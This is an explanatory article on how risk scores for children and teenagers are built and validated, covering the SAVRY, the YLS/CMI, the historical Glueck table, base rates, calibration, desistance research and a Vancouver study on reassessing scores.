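# Predicting the future behavior of children and adolescents: evidence from risk tools and what it means for predictive AI

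## How a risk score is made and tested, and how young people change

Risk assessment of young people (people under 18, unless a study covers another age range) estimates how likely a child or teenager is to do a particular thing in the future, such as commit a violent offence, drop out of school or attempt suicide. Juvenile courts use these estimates to decide whether to detain a teenager and how closely to supervise one. Police forces, schools and clinics use them to choose who gets extra attention, which may be unwelcome. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number or a category such as "high" that covers a stated period. Most scores are based on the assumption that a young person has a disposition, an underlying tendency to act in a certain way, and that it will hold steady for long enough to be worth measuring.

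### Building a score

Developers build a risk score from data on people whose later behavior is already known. They choose an outcome and a time period, such as a new arrest within two years of a court appearance, and then choose the inputs. Some inputs are static, such as past offences, which stay on the record and so cannot improve. Others are dynamic, such as friends, drug use or school attendance, which can improve.

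A rule then turns the inputs into a score. An actuarial tool adds up points for fixed items or applies weights that a statistical model has fitted to past cases. A machine-learning model uses more inputs and a more flexible rule. The main alternative to a scoring rule is structured professional judgment, in which a trained assessor rates a set list of factors and then decides the risk level. Two widely used juvenile risk tools are the YLS/CMI, which is actuarial, and the SAVRY, which relies on structured judgment.

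Any rule will fit the people it was built on better than it fits anyone else, because it reflects chance patterns in their data as well as patterns that hold for other people. So the last step is validation, in which researchers score a different group of people, wait, and compare the scores with what those people did.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Validation studies of risk tools commonly report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.7 means that the tool puts seven out of ten such pairs in the right order.

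To act on a ranking, a court needs a cut-off above which it treats someone as high risk. Two further measures describe how a cut-off performs. Sensitivity is the share of future reoffenders whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it leaves unflagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

Neither figure answers the question a judge is likely to ask, which is how often a "high risk" label turns out to be right. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group that does the predicted thing within the period:

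PPV = sens × base / (sens × base + (1 − spec) × (1 − base))

Suppose a tool with sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 scores 1,000 young people, of whom 20% will reoffend.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 380 flags are correct, a PPV of 37%, so most flags are false alarms. Of the 620 people without a flag, 560 (90%) do not reoffend, compared with 80% of the whole group. In total, the tool is right about 700 people, fewer than the 800 that a rule flagging nobody would get right. The tool still has some value, because the people it flags reoffend at nearly twice the average rate.

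A tool is well calibrated if its predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance should have the outcome. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a tool gives 500 teenagers a 10% chance of reoffending and another 500 a 40% chance, when the true rates are 5% and 20%. The court would expect 250 of them to reoffend, but only 125 would. The tool's AUC is 0.67. Correcting the predictions to 5% and 20% would not change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a study that reports the AUC alone cannot reveal the error.

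### Change in the person

Adolescence makes all of this harder. A young person may change after the assessment, and a new generation may behave differently from the one used to build the tool. Police and courts may also change what they do, which affects both the records and the people in them.

Offending becomes more common from childhood into the teens, peaks in late adolescence or early adulthood and then declines. Criminologists call this pattern the age–crime curve. *Adolescent Contact, Lasting Impact?* (Cauffman, Gillespie and Beardslee, 2023), a review of two long-running studies of young people in the US justice system, describes it in both self-reports and arrest records. *Adolescence-limited and life-course-persistent antisocial behavior* (Moffitt, 1993) puts the temporary rise in antisocial behavior at almost tenfold. Moffitt proposed that teenage delinquency conceals two groups,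 a small one that is antisocial at every stage of life and a larger one that is antisocial only in adolescence. If that is right, a risk score at sixteen has to distinguish the two groups at the age when they look most alike.

Personality researchers measure how stable dispositions are, known as rank-order stability, by testing the same people twice, years apart, and correlating the results. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place in the ranking, and 0 means the first ranking does not help predict the second. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years between tests. The average rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

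If a trait follows a bell curve at both tests, those figures mean that a child in the top half has about a 60% chance of still being there almost seven years later, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance is about 68% for a college student and about 77% for someone in their fifties or sixties.

*Personality stability and change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022), a later meta-analysis of stability data from 178,503 people, also found that personality becomes more stable through early life, but it found little further increase after age 25. The two meta-analyses disagree about middle age, but both find that personality is least stable before adulthood. Even so, the review *Psychosocial Processes and Mechanisms of Risk and Protection* reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.51 across adolescence for the Big Five (the five broad traits in the standard model of personality), which it describes as surprisingly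 high for a period of such upheaval. The correlations are below 1 partly because of measurement error, not only because teenagers change. A score can therefore capture some of a teenager's lasting disposition, but these figures apply only loosely to offending, which is not a personality trait.

Even when young people keep the same rank order of risk, everyone's risk can fall as the group matures. *Psychosocial (im)maturity from adolescence to early adulthood* (Monahan, Steinberg and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,088 serious juvenile offenders from age 14 to 25. It found that psychosocial maturity, the ability to control impulses, consider other people, wait for rewards and resist peer influence, kept growing into the mid-twenties, though less in those who continued offending. Such shared growth can leave a tool's AUC nearly unchanged while its predicted probabilities become increasingly too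 high.

The offenders in that analysis came from the Pathways to Desistance study, the best evidence available on how many serious young offenders stop offending, or "desist". The study enrolled 1,354 people in Philadelphia and Phoenix who had committed a serious offence, almost always a felony, between the ages of 14 and 17, and interviewed them repeatedly for seven years. *Trajectories of desistance and continuity in antisocial behavior following court adjudication* (Mulvey, Steinberg and colleagues, 2010) grouped the 1,119 males by how much offending they reported over the first three years, allowing for time spent locked up. One group, 8.7% of the sample, kept offending at a high rate. Another 14.6% started at a similarly high rate and fell to almost nothing. From two years after court onward, 73.8% of the sample reported very little or no crime. Cauffman and colleagues report that the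 persistent group was 7.5% over the longer follow-up, to about age 25.

The finding most relevant to risk scores is that the measures were much worse at separating high-rate offenders who persisted from those who stopped than at sorting the whole sample. Mulvey and colleagues had more than twenty measures from around the time of the court case, including past offending, drug use, friends, attitudes, parenting and neighborhood. These sorted the sample's five groups reasonably well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.51 (a rough gauge, from 0 to 1, of how much the measures improve on knowing nothing). For separating the persisters from the high-rate offenders who stopped, the figure was 0.24. Past offending, friends and drug use did not distinguish these two groups, but having a father with an arrest record (58% against 35%), ethnicity and weaker parental monitoring did.

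A court that had identified every high-rate offender and predicted that all of them would carry on would have been right in about 8.7 of every 23.3 cases, a PPV of 37%. The match with the invented example above is a coincidence, but that example is evidently not a harsh one.

Mulvey (2011), in *Highlights From Pathways to Desistance*, reports that lower substance use and steadier routines in housing, work and school did appear to separate the two groups. Drug use at the time of court had not distinguished them, so what happened afterwards probably mattered more, and a score calculated on the day of the hearing cannot include it.

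Palo Alto University's *Most Juveniles Who Commit Violent Offenses Do Not Reoffend in Adulthood* summarizes a Connecticut study with similar results. It included all 58,678 young people referred to court in the state between 2006 and 2012. A high-rate group of 3.7% accounted for 31.9% of the violent offences, and 74.2% of that group had stopped committing violent crimes in adulthood. Because the study spanned seven years and the average age at first offence was 14.7, it followed many of them for only a few years of adulthood.

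Official records for the Pathways sample, however, put reoffending over seven years at 75 to 80%, with the risk highest in the first months and falling steeply after that. Part of the gap between the records and the interviews may come from under-reporting in interviews, and the study also missed a third of those eligible at enrolment, according to *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22*. Most of the gap, though, probably exists because they measure different things. One arrest in seven years makes a person a recidivist in the official figures, while the interview analysis tracked how much crime people were committing. A tool that flagged everyone in this sample would be right more than three times in four if it predicted "any new arrest within seven years", but less than one time in ten if it predicted sustained high-rate offending. The choice of outcome therefore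 determines what "high risk" means, though it can look like a technicality to the people building the tool.

### Change between generations

Teenagers are arrested far less often today than in the 1990s. In the United States, the juvenile arrest rate for violent crime fell from 976 per 100,000 in 1994 to 242 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). Butts and Moreno (2025) calculate in *Minor Role IV* that violent-crime arrests fell 67% between 1995 and 2024 for people under 18, but only 21% for those aged 25 and over.

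The drop in teenage arrests has been large enough to change the shape of the age–crime curve. Among American men, the age with the highest arrest rate rose from about 18 to 27 by 2019, according to *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024). A follow-up using 2024 figures, *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025), puts the peak for all arrests at 32. A third analysis, *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025), still places the peak in the late teens up to 2019, but it also finds that the curve has flattened and that falling teenage arrests are a main reason.

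When researchers follow one birth cohort through time, most types of offending still peak in the teenage years and then decline. An arrest curve for a single year can look different because it compares people from different generations, such as 17-year-olds and 32-year-olds. If the younger generation offends less at every age, the older one's arrest rates look high by comparison. An item such as "age 16" may therefore keep its place in a risk tool's ranking while the probability attached to it becomes badly out of date.

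If the base rate in the worked example fell by 75%, as the juvenile violent arrest rate did, it would go from 20% to 5%. With sensitivity and specificity still at 0.7, the tool would flag 35 people correctly and 285 wrongly. Its PPV would drop from 37% to 11% without any change to the tool.

Real tools score people who are already in trouble, whose base rate may not follow that of their whole age group. *Are Younger Generations Committing Less Crime?* (Lofstrom, Martin and colleagues, 2023) found that violent offending in California was 20 to 25% lower among people born in 1993 or later than in earlier generations, after adjusting for age and for conditions that affected everyone. Fewer people were offending, but those arrested had about 5% more violent arrests each. The brief still recommends adjusting risk tools for the decline. Skipping this adjustment causes an error called cohort bias,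 which researchers measured directly by applying a Chicago model to children born a few years later.

### Change in how institutions respond

Arrest rates depend on how police work as well as on what young people do. Between 2019 and 2020, the juvenile arrest rate for drug offenses fell 48%, from about 483 to 252 per 100,000. The Council on Criminal Justice links the general fall in arrests that year to the pandemic, which changed both public behavior and policing, and the two effects can't be separated using arrest counts. To the extent that police were making fewer arrests for the same behavior, a tool built on 2019 drug arrests would have overstated the risk of arrest in 2020 for a teenager whose behavior had not changed.

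Institutions can also change the behavior itself. In the Pathways sample, time in an institution was associated with less self-reported offending in four of the five groups, but with slightly more in the group that offended least. Mulvey and colleagues estimate that each 10% rise in the share of time spent inside was associated with an increase of under 7% in that group's already very low rate. Other differences between the young people who were sent away and those who were not may partly explain the increase. Even so, this group had little offending left to prevent and spent close to a third of the three years in institutions.

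If a score helps send such a teenager to an institution, and the teenager is arrested after release, the arrest is recorded as a fact about the teenager. Developers may then use that record to build the next version of the tool. This is a feedback loop, in which acting on a score changes the data used to build later ones.

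## Two widely used juvenile risk tools, the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI

The most studied tools for scoring young people who have already offended are the SAVRY, short for Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, and the YLS/CMI, short for Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. Probation officers, detention staff and clinicians fill them in, and the results inform decisions about supervision and services. Both tools descend from scoring tables of the early twentieth century. The best known of these tables for children was meant to identify future delinquents at age six, but it had problems with its base rate, cut-off and outcome measure.

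### The Glueck table and its test in New York

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published one of the earliest such tables in 1928. *Protective Factors in Risk Assessment Schemes for Adolescents* (Dickens and O'Shea, 2017) reports that he gave adult parolees one point for each of 21 risk factors and treated those above a cut-off as high risk. The YLS/CMI still counts points this way. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, at Harvard, gave some factors more weight than others and later applied the method to children.

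*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces both projects to the eugenic belief that an inferior class of people commits most crime. The Gluecks thought that children were born with criminal tendencies of varying strength. They believed good supervision, discipline and affection could tame these tendencies, but that it was too late by the time of a first arrest. In 1952 they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that the "Thieves, Murderers and Rapists of the Future" were already recognizable in kindergarten.

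The Gluecks' table came from *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency* (1950), which compared 500 delinquent boys, nearly all of them in institutions, with 500 Boston schoolboys who had no official record. All were 11 to 17 years old. From some 400 measures the Gluecks chose five, all concerning the family: the father's discipline, the mother's supervision, the father's affection, the mother's affection and the family's cohesiveness. *A Review of the Literature on the Early Identification of Delinquent-Prone Children* (Wedge, 1978) lists the weights, each of which is the percentage of boys in a category who were delinquent. A boy with an overstrict or erratic father scored 72.5, because 72.5% of the boys with such fathers were in the delinquent group. He scored another 83.2 if his mother's supervision was unsuitable, 33.8 if his father was warm, 43.1 if his mother was warm and 61.3 if the family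 had some cohesiveness. A boy with all five of these scores had a total of 293.9, which put him in a band to which the Gluecks attached a 63.5% chance of delinquency. They classed every boy at 250 or above as a potential delinquent.

In 1952 and 1953, the New York City Youth Board used the Glueck table to score six-year-old boys entering first grade at two schools in high-delinquency areas of the Bronx. *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table* (Voss, 1963) evaluates the original scores after nine years, when the boys were about 15. The table had flagged 70 of 221 boys, and 24 of the 70 had become delinquent, a PPV of 34%. It had missed only six delinquents. It was right about 77% of the boys, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 86%.

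Voss's estimate assumes that five of 11 delinquent boys had been over the original cut-off. Voss had to guess this number because the Board had reported its results only for a shortened table. The PPV would be 27% if none of the 11 had been over the cut-off and 43% if all of them had, so most of the flags were wrong in either case.

The base rate explains much of this. Half of the boys in the Gluecks' sample were delinquent, compared with 14% of the boys in New York. In a group where half the boys were delinquent, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given the table a PPV of 77%.

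The table also flagged 50 of 131 Black boys (38%) but 9 of 53 white boys (17%). The Gluecks' sample had contained no Black boys. By Voss's reconstruction, among boys who still had no delinquency record nine years later, the table had flagged 30% of the Black boys and 14% of the white boys. The gap may be partly due to the raters' early rule that only two-parent homes could get the best mark for cohesiveness.

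The Youth Board then changed the table. It dropped the two affection factors, on which raters often disagreed, and re-rated the boys, which brought the share flagged close to the local delinquency rate. Of the 33 boys whom the final version flagged, 28 had become delinquent by 17, a PPV of 85%. The Harvard Crimson had already reported, after seven years, that the Gluecks' chart was "almost 100 per cent accurate". Another critic, Kahn, whom Wedge cites at length, objected that the Board had altered the scale to suit these boys while the test was still running. The objection is fair, although the 85% is not pure hindsight, because the first re-rating came about five years in, before most of the boys had reached the age at which delinquency becomes common. Nobody had tried the final version on a new group.

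### What assessors rate

The SAVRY has 24 risk items and six protective items. The assessor interviews the young person and a parent, reads the available records, and rates each risk item low, moderate or high against a written description.

| SAVRY section | Items |
|---|---|
| Historical (10) | past violence; past nonviolent offending; early start to violence; failure under earlier supervision; self-harm or suicide attempts; violence in the home; maltreatment in childhood; a parent's criminality; early loss of a caregiver; poor school achievement |
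| Social and contextual (6) | delinquent friends; rejection by peers; stress and poor coping; poor parental management; lack of support; disorganized neighborhood |
| Individual (8) | negative attitudes; risk-taking and impulsivity; substance use; trouble managing anger; low empathy or remorse; attention and hyperactivity problems; poor compliance; low commitment to school |
| Protective (6) | prosocial activities; strong social support; strong attachments; positive attitude to help and authority; strong commitment to school; resilient personality |

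The SAVRY manual gives no formula for combining the ratings. The assessor may mark an item as critical for a particular teenager and may consider things outside the list, such as access to a gun. The assessor then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. Researchers who want a number score the items 0, 1 or 2 and add them up for a total between 0 and 48.

The YLS/CMI has 42 items in eight areas: offences (5), family and parenting (6), school or work (7), friends (4), substance use (5), leisure (3), personality and behavior (7) and attitudes (5). The assessor ticks the items that apply and counts them. In the original version, a total of 0 to 8 is low risk, 9 to 22 moderate, 23 to 34 high and 35 to 42 very high. The assessor must start from this level but can override it.

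The YLS/CMI adds up ticked items, which makes sense if the number of problems matters more than which problems they are. The SAVRY is based on the assumption that one factor may matter a great deal for one teenager and hardly at all for another. Both tools are also used to plan help, which is why so many of their items are dynamic. In the YLS/CMI, only the five offence items are about the past record, and a caseworker could in principle do something about nearly all the others.

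### How well the scores rank young people

Reviews have found that both tools do better than chance, by a moderate margin. *Risk Assessment with Young Offenders* (Olver, Stockdale and Wormith, 2009) based its main analysis on 44 studies of the SAVRY, youth versions of the Level of Service Inventory (which include the YLS/CMI) and a psychopathy checklist. All three predicted general, nonviolent and violent reoffending about equally well. *The predictive validity of youth violence risk assessment tools* (Koh, Chu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies with 9,307 participants and found that the tools tested, most often the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI, were at least moderately accurate.

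*A comparative study of violence risk assessment tools* (2011) ranked nine instruments, most of them for adults, using 68 studies with 25,980 participants. The SAVRY ranked highest, and the adult relative of the YLS/CMI was among the lowest. This fits poorly with the finding by Olver and colleagues that no juvenile tool was better than another. The studies also differed in their participants, settings and outcomes, so the ranking may reflect those differences as much as differences between the tools.

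SBU, the Swedish government agency that evaluates health care and social services, made a more demanding assessment. Its *Risk and needs assessment regarding reoffending in adolescents* drew on 43 articles and 21,698 young people, 82% of them boys. To count as useful, a tool needed an AUC of at least 0.65, a sensitivity of at least 0.56 and a specificity of at least 0.71. SBU had moderate certainty that structured tools reach the minimum AUC for violent and other reoffending. Its certainty was low for specificity and very low for sensitivity, mostly because only a few small studies reported those figures. SBU therefore has some confidence in the tools' ability to rank young people by risk, but much less in their ability to identify those who will reoffend.

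In SBU's appendix, *Characteristics of included studies* (2019), the AUC of the YLS/CMI for any reoffending varies by place, from 0.60 among 1,720 young people at an American court to 0.83 among 210 in a Spanish province. SBU considers the largest study, of 4,401 young offenders in Australia, to be at low risk of bias. Clinicians there scored the tool as part of their ordinary work, and the AUC was 0.69 for any new conviction within a year and 0.67 for a violent one. When American probation officers scored 359 young people, the AUC was 0.65 for any new court petition but 0.57 for a violent one, which is not distinguishable from guessing. However, only 21 of them had a violent petition, too few to settle whether the tool predicts violence in that group.

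Researchers with time and training may score more carefully than busy officers, so studies in ordinary working conditions matter. Lawing, Childs and colleagues, in *Use of Structured Professional Judgment by Probation Officers to Assess Risk* (2017), followed 505 young people on probation in a southern US state for a year after officers with two days of training had scored them on the SAVRY. During the year, 35% had a new petition of any kind and 12% had one for violence. Each extra point on the summed score was associated with a 4% higher rate of reoffending, so a teenager ten points above another would reoffend at about 1.5 times the rate. That is useful information, but far from enough to tell which of the two will reoffend. In 55 cases scored by both an officer and a researcher, agreement on the total was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect).

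All this evidence covers short periods. Olver and colleagues note that the juvenile follow-ups were brief compared with those in the adult literature, which lasted about five years. Most serious young offenders offend less or stop within a few years, so a tool that ranks them well over twelve months may do worse over ten years.

### What a "high risk" rating amounts to

SBU's appendix gives the share of young people at each YLS/CMI level who reoffended in three of the studies.

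| Group | Follow-up and outcome | AUC | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American court, boys | 2 years, new petition | 0.62 | 29% | 54% | 61% |
| American court, girls | 2 years, new petition | 0.57 | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Singapore, both sexes | 4.8 years on average, new conviction | 0.64 | 15% | 39% | 53% |
| Another American court, short version of the tool | 2 years, new petition | 0.67 | 16% | 35% | 43% |

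Between 40% and 61% of the young people rated high reoffended, so a "high" rating can correspond to quite different probabilities. At the first American court, girls rated medium and girls rated high reoffended at about the same rate.

Of the 1,226 young people in the Singapore study who had a new conviction, 886 (72%) had been rated medium risk and only 276 high risk. Those rated high were about 1.4 times as likely to reoffend as the average young person in the study. A low rating was more informative, since 85% of that group had no new conviction in nearly five years, compared with 62% of everyone in the study.

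Violence is rarer, so flags for violence are wrong more often. Suppose a tool just met SBU's minimum sensitivity and specificity, and officers used it on the 505 probationers that Lawing and colleagues followed. About 51% of those flagged for any new petition would have one within a year, but only about 21% of those flagged for violence would have a new petition for violence in that time.

Critics sometimes overstate how poorly risk tools predict. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* summarizes a review of tools for all ages, with 24,827 participants, of whom 24% offended. Of the people the tools flagged as a risk for violence, 41% went on to offend. The summary calls that no better than chance, but it is a real improvement on the 24% base rate. For a decision to lock someone up, though, the figure that matters is the 59% of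 flagged people who did not offend.

### Whether judgment and protective factors help

The SAVRY leaves the final risk rating to the assessor, on the theory that a trained person can see which factors matter in an individual case. The evidence for this is weak. Vincent, Chapman and Cook (2011), in *Risk-Needs Assessment in Juvenile Justice*, followed 480 boys for five years after detention staff had scored them. Boys rated moderate or high risk were more likely to be rearrested, but the ratings added no predictive value beyond the summed item scores. SBU's appendix has a similar result for the YLS/CMI from Ontario, where probation officers could override the risk level. Among 185 boys, the total score had an AUC of 0.70 for violent reoffending. After the officers' adjustments, the AUC was 0.60, with a margin of error that included 0.5. The two margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence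 that overrides make predictions less accurate, but it gives no sign that they help.

Some items predict reoffending better than others. Lawing and colleagues found that each step up on the anger item went with a 69% higher rate of any reoffending and a 90% higher rate of violent reoffending, while a history of maltreatment predicted neither. Defenders of professional judgment can cite this difference, but it is an average, and a formula could use it as easily as an officer could. The study tested only summed scores and single items, not the officers' final ratings.

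Studies also disagree on which items matter. Social and contextual items best predicted violent rearrest over five years among the boys in detention, but they had no clear relation to violence over one year among Lawing's probationers. Lawing's study had only about 60 violent reoffenders, and the two samples differed in several ways, so there is no good reason yet to prefer either result.

Protective factors appeal to staff who work with teenagers, because they worry about the harm of describing a young person only by deficits. Dickens and O'Shea looked for evidence that these factors improve prediction. Of nine tools for adolescents that included them, only three had been tested for accuracy, and only the SAVRY more than once. Their meta-analysis found no improvement over risk factors alone, probably because the two kinds of factor overlap. The SAVRY counts low commitment to school as a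 risk factor and strong commitment as a protective one, so an assessor who has rated one has largely rated the other. Protective items may still be useful for planning help, which accuracy studies do not measure.

Dynamic items, which can change over time, have done better. Vincent, Perrault and colleagues (2012), in *Developmental Issues in Risk Assessment*, tracked 674 young offenders for an average of 14.5 months and found that the SAVRY's dynamic items improved prediction beyond the static items alone for every type of reoffending except probation violations. Officers rated these items only once, so the study could not show whether rescoring them as a teenager changes improves prediction further. Researchers in Vancouver have tested this.

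### Age as an input

Neither tool has an item for current age, but age still affects scores. A 17-year-old has had four more years than a 13-year-old to build up a record, and the SAVRY includes an item for an early start to violence. The same score might therefore mean different things at different ages.

Vincent and colleagues compared offenders aged 12 and under, 13 to 15, and 16 to 18 in a sample of 674, and found that age did not appear to change the relation between the SAVRY score and reoffending. This is reassuring for agencies that use one tool for all ages, but they tested only whether reoffending rises with the score to the same degree in each age group. One group could still reoffend more than another at every score, in which case the same score would correspond to different probabilities of reoffending. The follow-up of little more than a year was also too short to show whether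 the 16-year-olds' scores still predicted reoffending at 20.

Many risk tools for adults include age, and younger people get higher scores. Suppose that, among people with identical records, 40% of 18-year-olds and 20% of 40-year-olds reoffend within two years. A well-calibrated tool that uses age will give the 18-year-old twice the risk. But courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because teenagers have less control over their impulses and more capacity to change. Youth then becomes a reason for a lighter sentence when the judge considers blame and for a heavier one when the judge considers the score. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" can't tell how much of it comes from age, and may take it as a judgment of the defendant's character.

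The part of a risk score that comes from youth is the part most likely to disappear on its own as the person gets older. A two-year estimate for an 18-year-old may therefore be accurate and still be a poor basis for a ten-year sentence. Because of cohort bias, a weight for youth based on 1990s data may be too high even for a two-year estimate.

Leaving age out also has a drawback. If younger and older offenders with the same record reoffend at different rates, a tool without age will overestimate one group's risk and underestimate the other's. A court could avoid the conflict by keeping age in the prediction and showing its contribution separately, so that the judge could decide how much of it should count.

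### What happens when agencies adopt the tools

The best argument for these tools is that they could help courts keep low-risk teenagers out of institutions. In the Pathways study, the young people who offended least still spent nearly a third of a three-year period in institutions. If a low score persuaded a court to send such teenagers home, the gain could be large. SBU also has more confidence that the tools can identify low-risk young people (low certainty) than those at medium or high risk (very low certainty).

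Lawing and colleagues cite earlier studies in which using risk tools led to fewer out-of-home placements, less reoffending and smaller racial disparities in decisions. These effects depend on how an agency uses the scores. The tool doesn't affect a placement decision if the officer fills in the form afterward, and placements could rise if an agency uses high scores to justify more detention.

SBU's review allowed for randomized trials and other controlled comparisons of how well tools help manage risk, but it ended up with 41 articles on accuracy and two on the experiences of professionals. The professionals found that the tools gave their assessments depth and transparency but took a lot of time. SBU found no studies of cost-effectiveness and called for research on possible harms.

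Research on the tools' accuracy gives some grounds for concern about race. *A comparative study of violence risk assessment tools* found that the instruments were more accurate in mostly White samples. Vincent and colleagues studied detained boys and found some variation between racial and ethnic groups in how well the SAVRY predicted reoffending. In Lawing's sample, which was 74% Black, the score predicted reoffending after adjustment for race, but that does not show that it predicted equally well for each group. All of these studies used official records of some kind. If police arrest Black teenagers more readily for the same behavior, a tool may predict arrests accurately for everyone and still overstate how much crime Black teenagers commit.

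Defenders of the tools reply that the alternative is an official's unaided opinion, which may be just as biased and is harder to inspect. Lawing and colleagues cite studies in which unstructured judgments were unreliable and the SAVRY outperformed them. SBU could not confirm the comparison. The studies of unaided assessment differed so much that the agency did not combine them, and it concluded that nobody knows how good such assessment is. It also noted that judging a young person wrongly raises much the same ethical problem with or without a tool.

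Stevenson and Cox argue that a 45% chance of rearrest might reflect either the person or the person's circumstances, and more accurate prediction would not solve this problem. Their example is a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich, who is at high risk of theft for reasons unrelated to character. Many of the things the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI measure are circumstances, including parents, friends and neighborhood. These items are good reasons to offer a family help but poor reasons to detain a child, and the total score combines them with the child's own record. Stevenson and Cox do not think that eugenic origins discredit the modern tools, and they accept that agencies could use risk scores to direct support instead of confinement.

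Even then, the support given to flagged children has to work. At least a handful of American schools adopted the Glueck table. Stevenson and Cox report that later evaluations found it predictive, but that the programs meant to keep those children out of trouble mostly failed.

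## Reassessing the same teenagers every three months in Vancouver

Most items on the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI measure things that can change, so experts advise agencies to score a teenager again at least every six months. Models for Change's *To Monitor Changing Risks and Needs, Repeat Assessment of Young Offenders* (2014), a policy brief that draws on the Pathways study, recommends periodic assessment for as long as a young person is in the justice system. Before 2016, few researchers had checked whether a newer score predicts better than the old one. *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?* (Viljoen, Gray and colleagues, 2016) reports a test on 156 young people on probation in Greater Vancouver.

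The researchers gave three reasons why reassessment might help. The shelf-life hypothesis is that a score goes out of date, so it should predict the next few months better than the second year. The dynamic change hypothesis is that changes in the score are informative, so a teenager whose score rises should go on to offend more. The familiarity hypothesis is that assessors score more accurately after getting to know the teenager.

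### Five assessments in a year

Nineteen research assistants, all psychology students or graduates, did the assessments. They interviewed each young person at a probation office or in a public place such as a coffee shop, read the justice file and scored both tools. They then tried to repeat this every three months for a year. They completed 156 first assessments and 468 repeats, 624 in total. Eighty-three young people completed all four repeats, and 11 completed none. In 13% of the repeats, the assistants could not arrange an interview and scored the tools from the file alone.

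The participants were 12 to 18 years old, with an average age of 16.4. About two-thirds were male, and about two-thirds had no charges before the offence that put them on probation. Fewer than half of the eligible young people took part, and those who refused or could not be found may have had less settled lives.

Viljoen and colleagues used a province-wide database to track everyone's charges for two years after the first assessment. Sixty-nine young people (44%) had a new charge of any kind, including breach of probation, and 31 (20%) had one for violence. At each interview, the assistants also asked about 23 kinds of offence over the previous three months.

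### Whether a score expires

To test the shelf-life hypothesis, Viljoen and colleagues calculated the AUC of the first score at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each time comparing everyone who had reoffended by then with everyone who had not. For any reoffending, the SAVRY's AUCs were 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.72, and the YLS/CMI's were 0.73, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.71.

A simple model shows what expiry would have looked like. Suppose that the scores of reoffenders and of everyone else follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Pick one person at random from each group. The difference between their scores is *d* on average and has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the reoffender scored higher is

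AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With *d* = 0.8, the AUC is Φ(0.57) = 0.71, about the Vancouver figure. If teenagers change and the old score slowly loses touch with them, *d* shrinks. The table shows the AUC for offences committed at a given time after the assessment if the signal keeps 90% or 70% of its strength each year.

| Years since assessment | 90% kept each year | 70% kept each year |
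|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The Vancouver AUCs do not fall to 0.61, but they are a weak test because they are cumulative. Of the 69 young people who reoffended within two years, 36 did so in the first three months, and these early cases still count in the 24-month figure. Viljoen and colleagues also ran a better test by calculating the first score's AUC separately for each period.

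| Period after first assessment | Share with a new charge | SAVRY AUC | YLS/CMI AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 23.1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 3–6 months | 17.3% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 6–12 months | 19.2% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 12–24 months | 25.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 |

If the signal kept 70% of its strength each year, the AUC for offences in the second year would be about 0.63. The SAVRY's AUC was 0.75, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 0.84, so decay that fast looks unlikely. The YLS/CMI's margin, 0.63 to 0.81, only just reaches the predicted value. The evidence on violence is much weaker, because only 20 young people had a violent charge in the second year. The SAVRY's margin for violence ran from 0.58 to 0.82, which is consistent with a 30% annual loss.

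The study could not have detected a slower loss, even for general reoffending. If the score kept 90% of its signal each year, the second-year AUC would be about 0.69, well inside both margins, yet the score would be of little use after ten years. The true figure may be close to this. *Are Adolescent Risk Assessment Tools Sensitive to Change?*, a companion paper by Viljoen, Shaffer and colleagues from the same project, reports how well young people kept their rank over twelve months, with correlations of 0.78 on the SAVRY and 0.75 on the YLS/CMI. Some of the movement in rank was only disagreement between raters. Dividing by the agreement between two raters (0.91 and 0.82) gives about 0.86 and 0.91, which would mean a loss of roughly a tenth of the signal each year. This estimate is rough and may be too optimistic, because the same assistant usually did the rescoring and may have remembered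 the earlier ratings.

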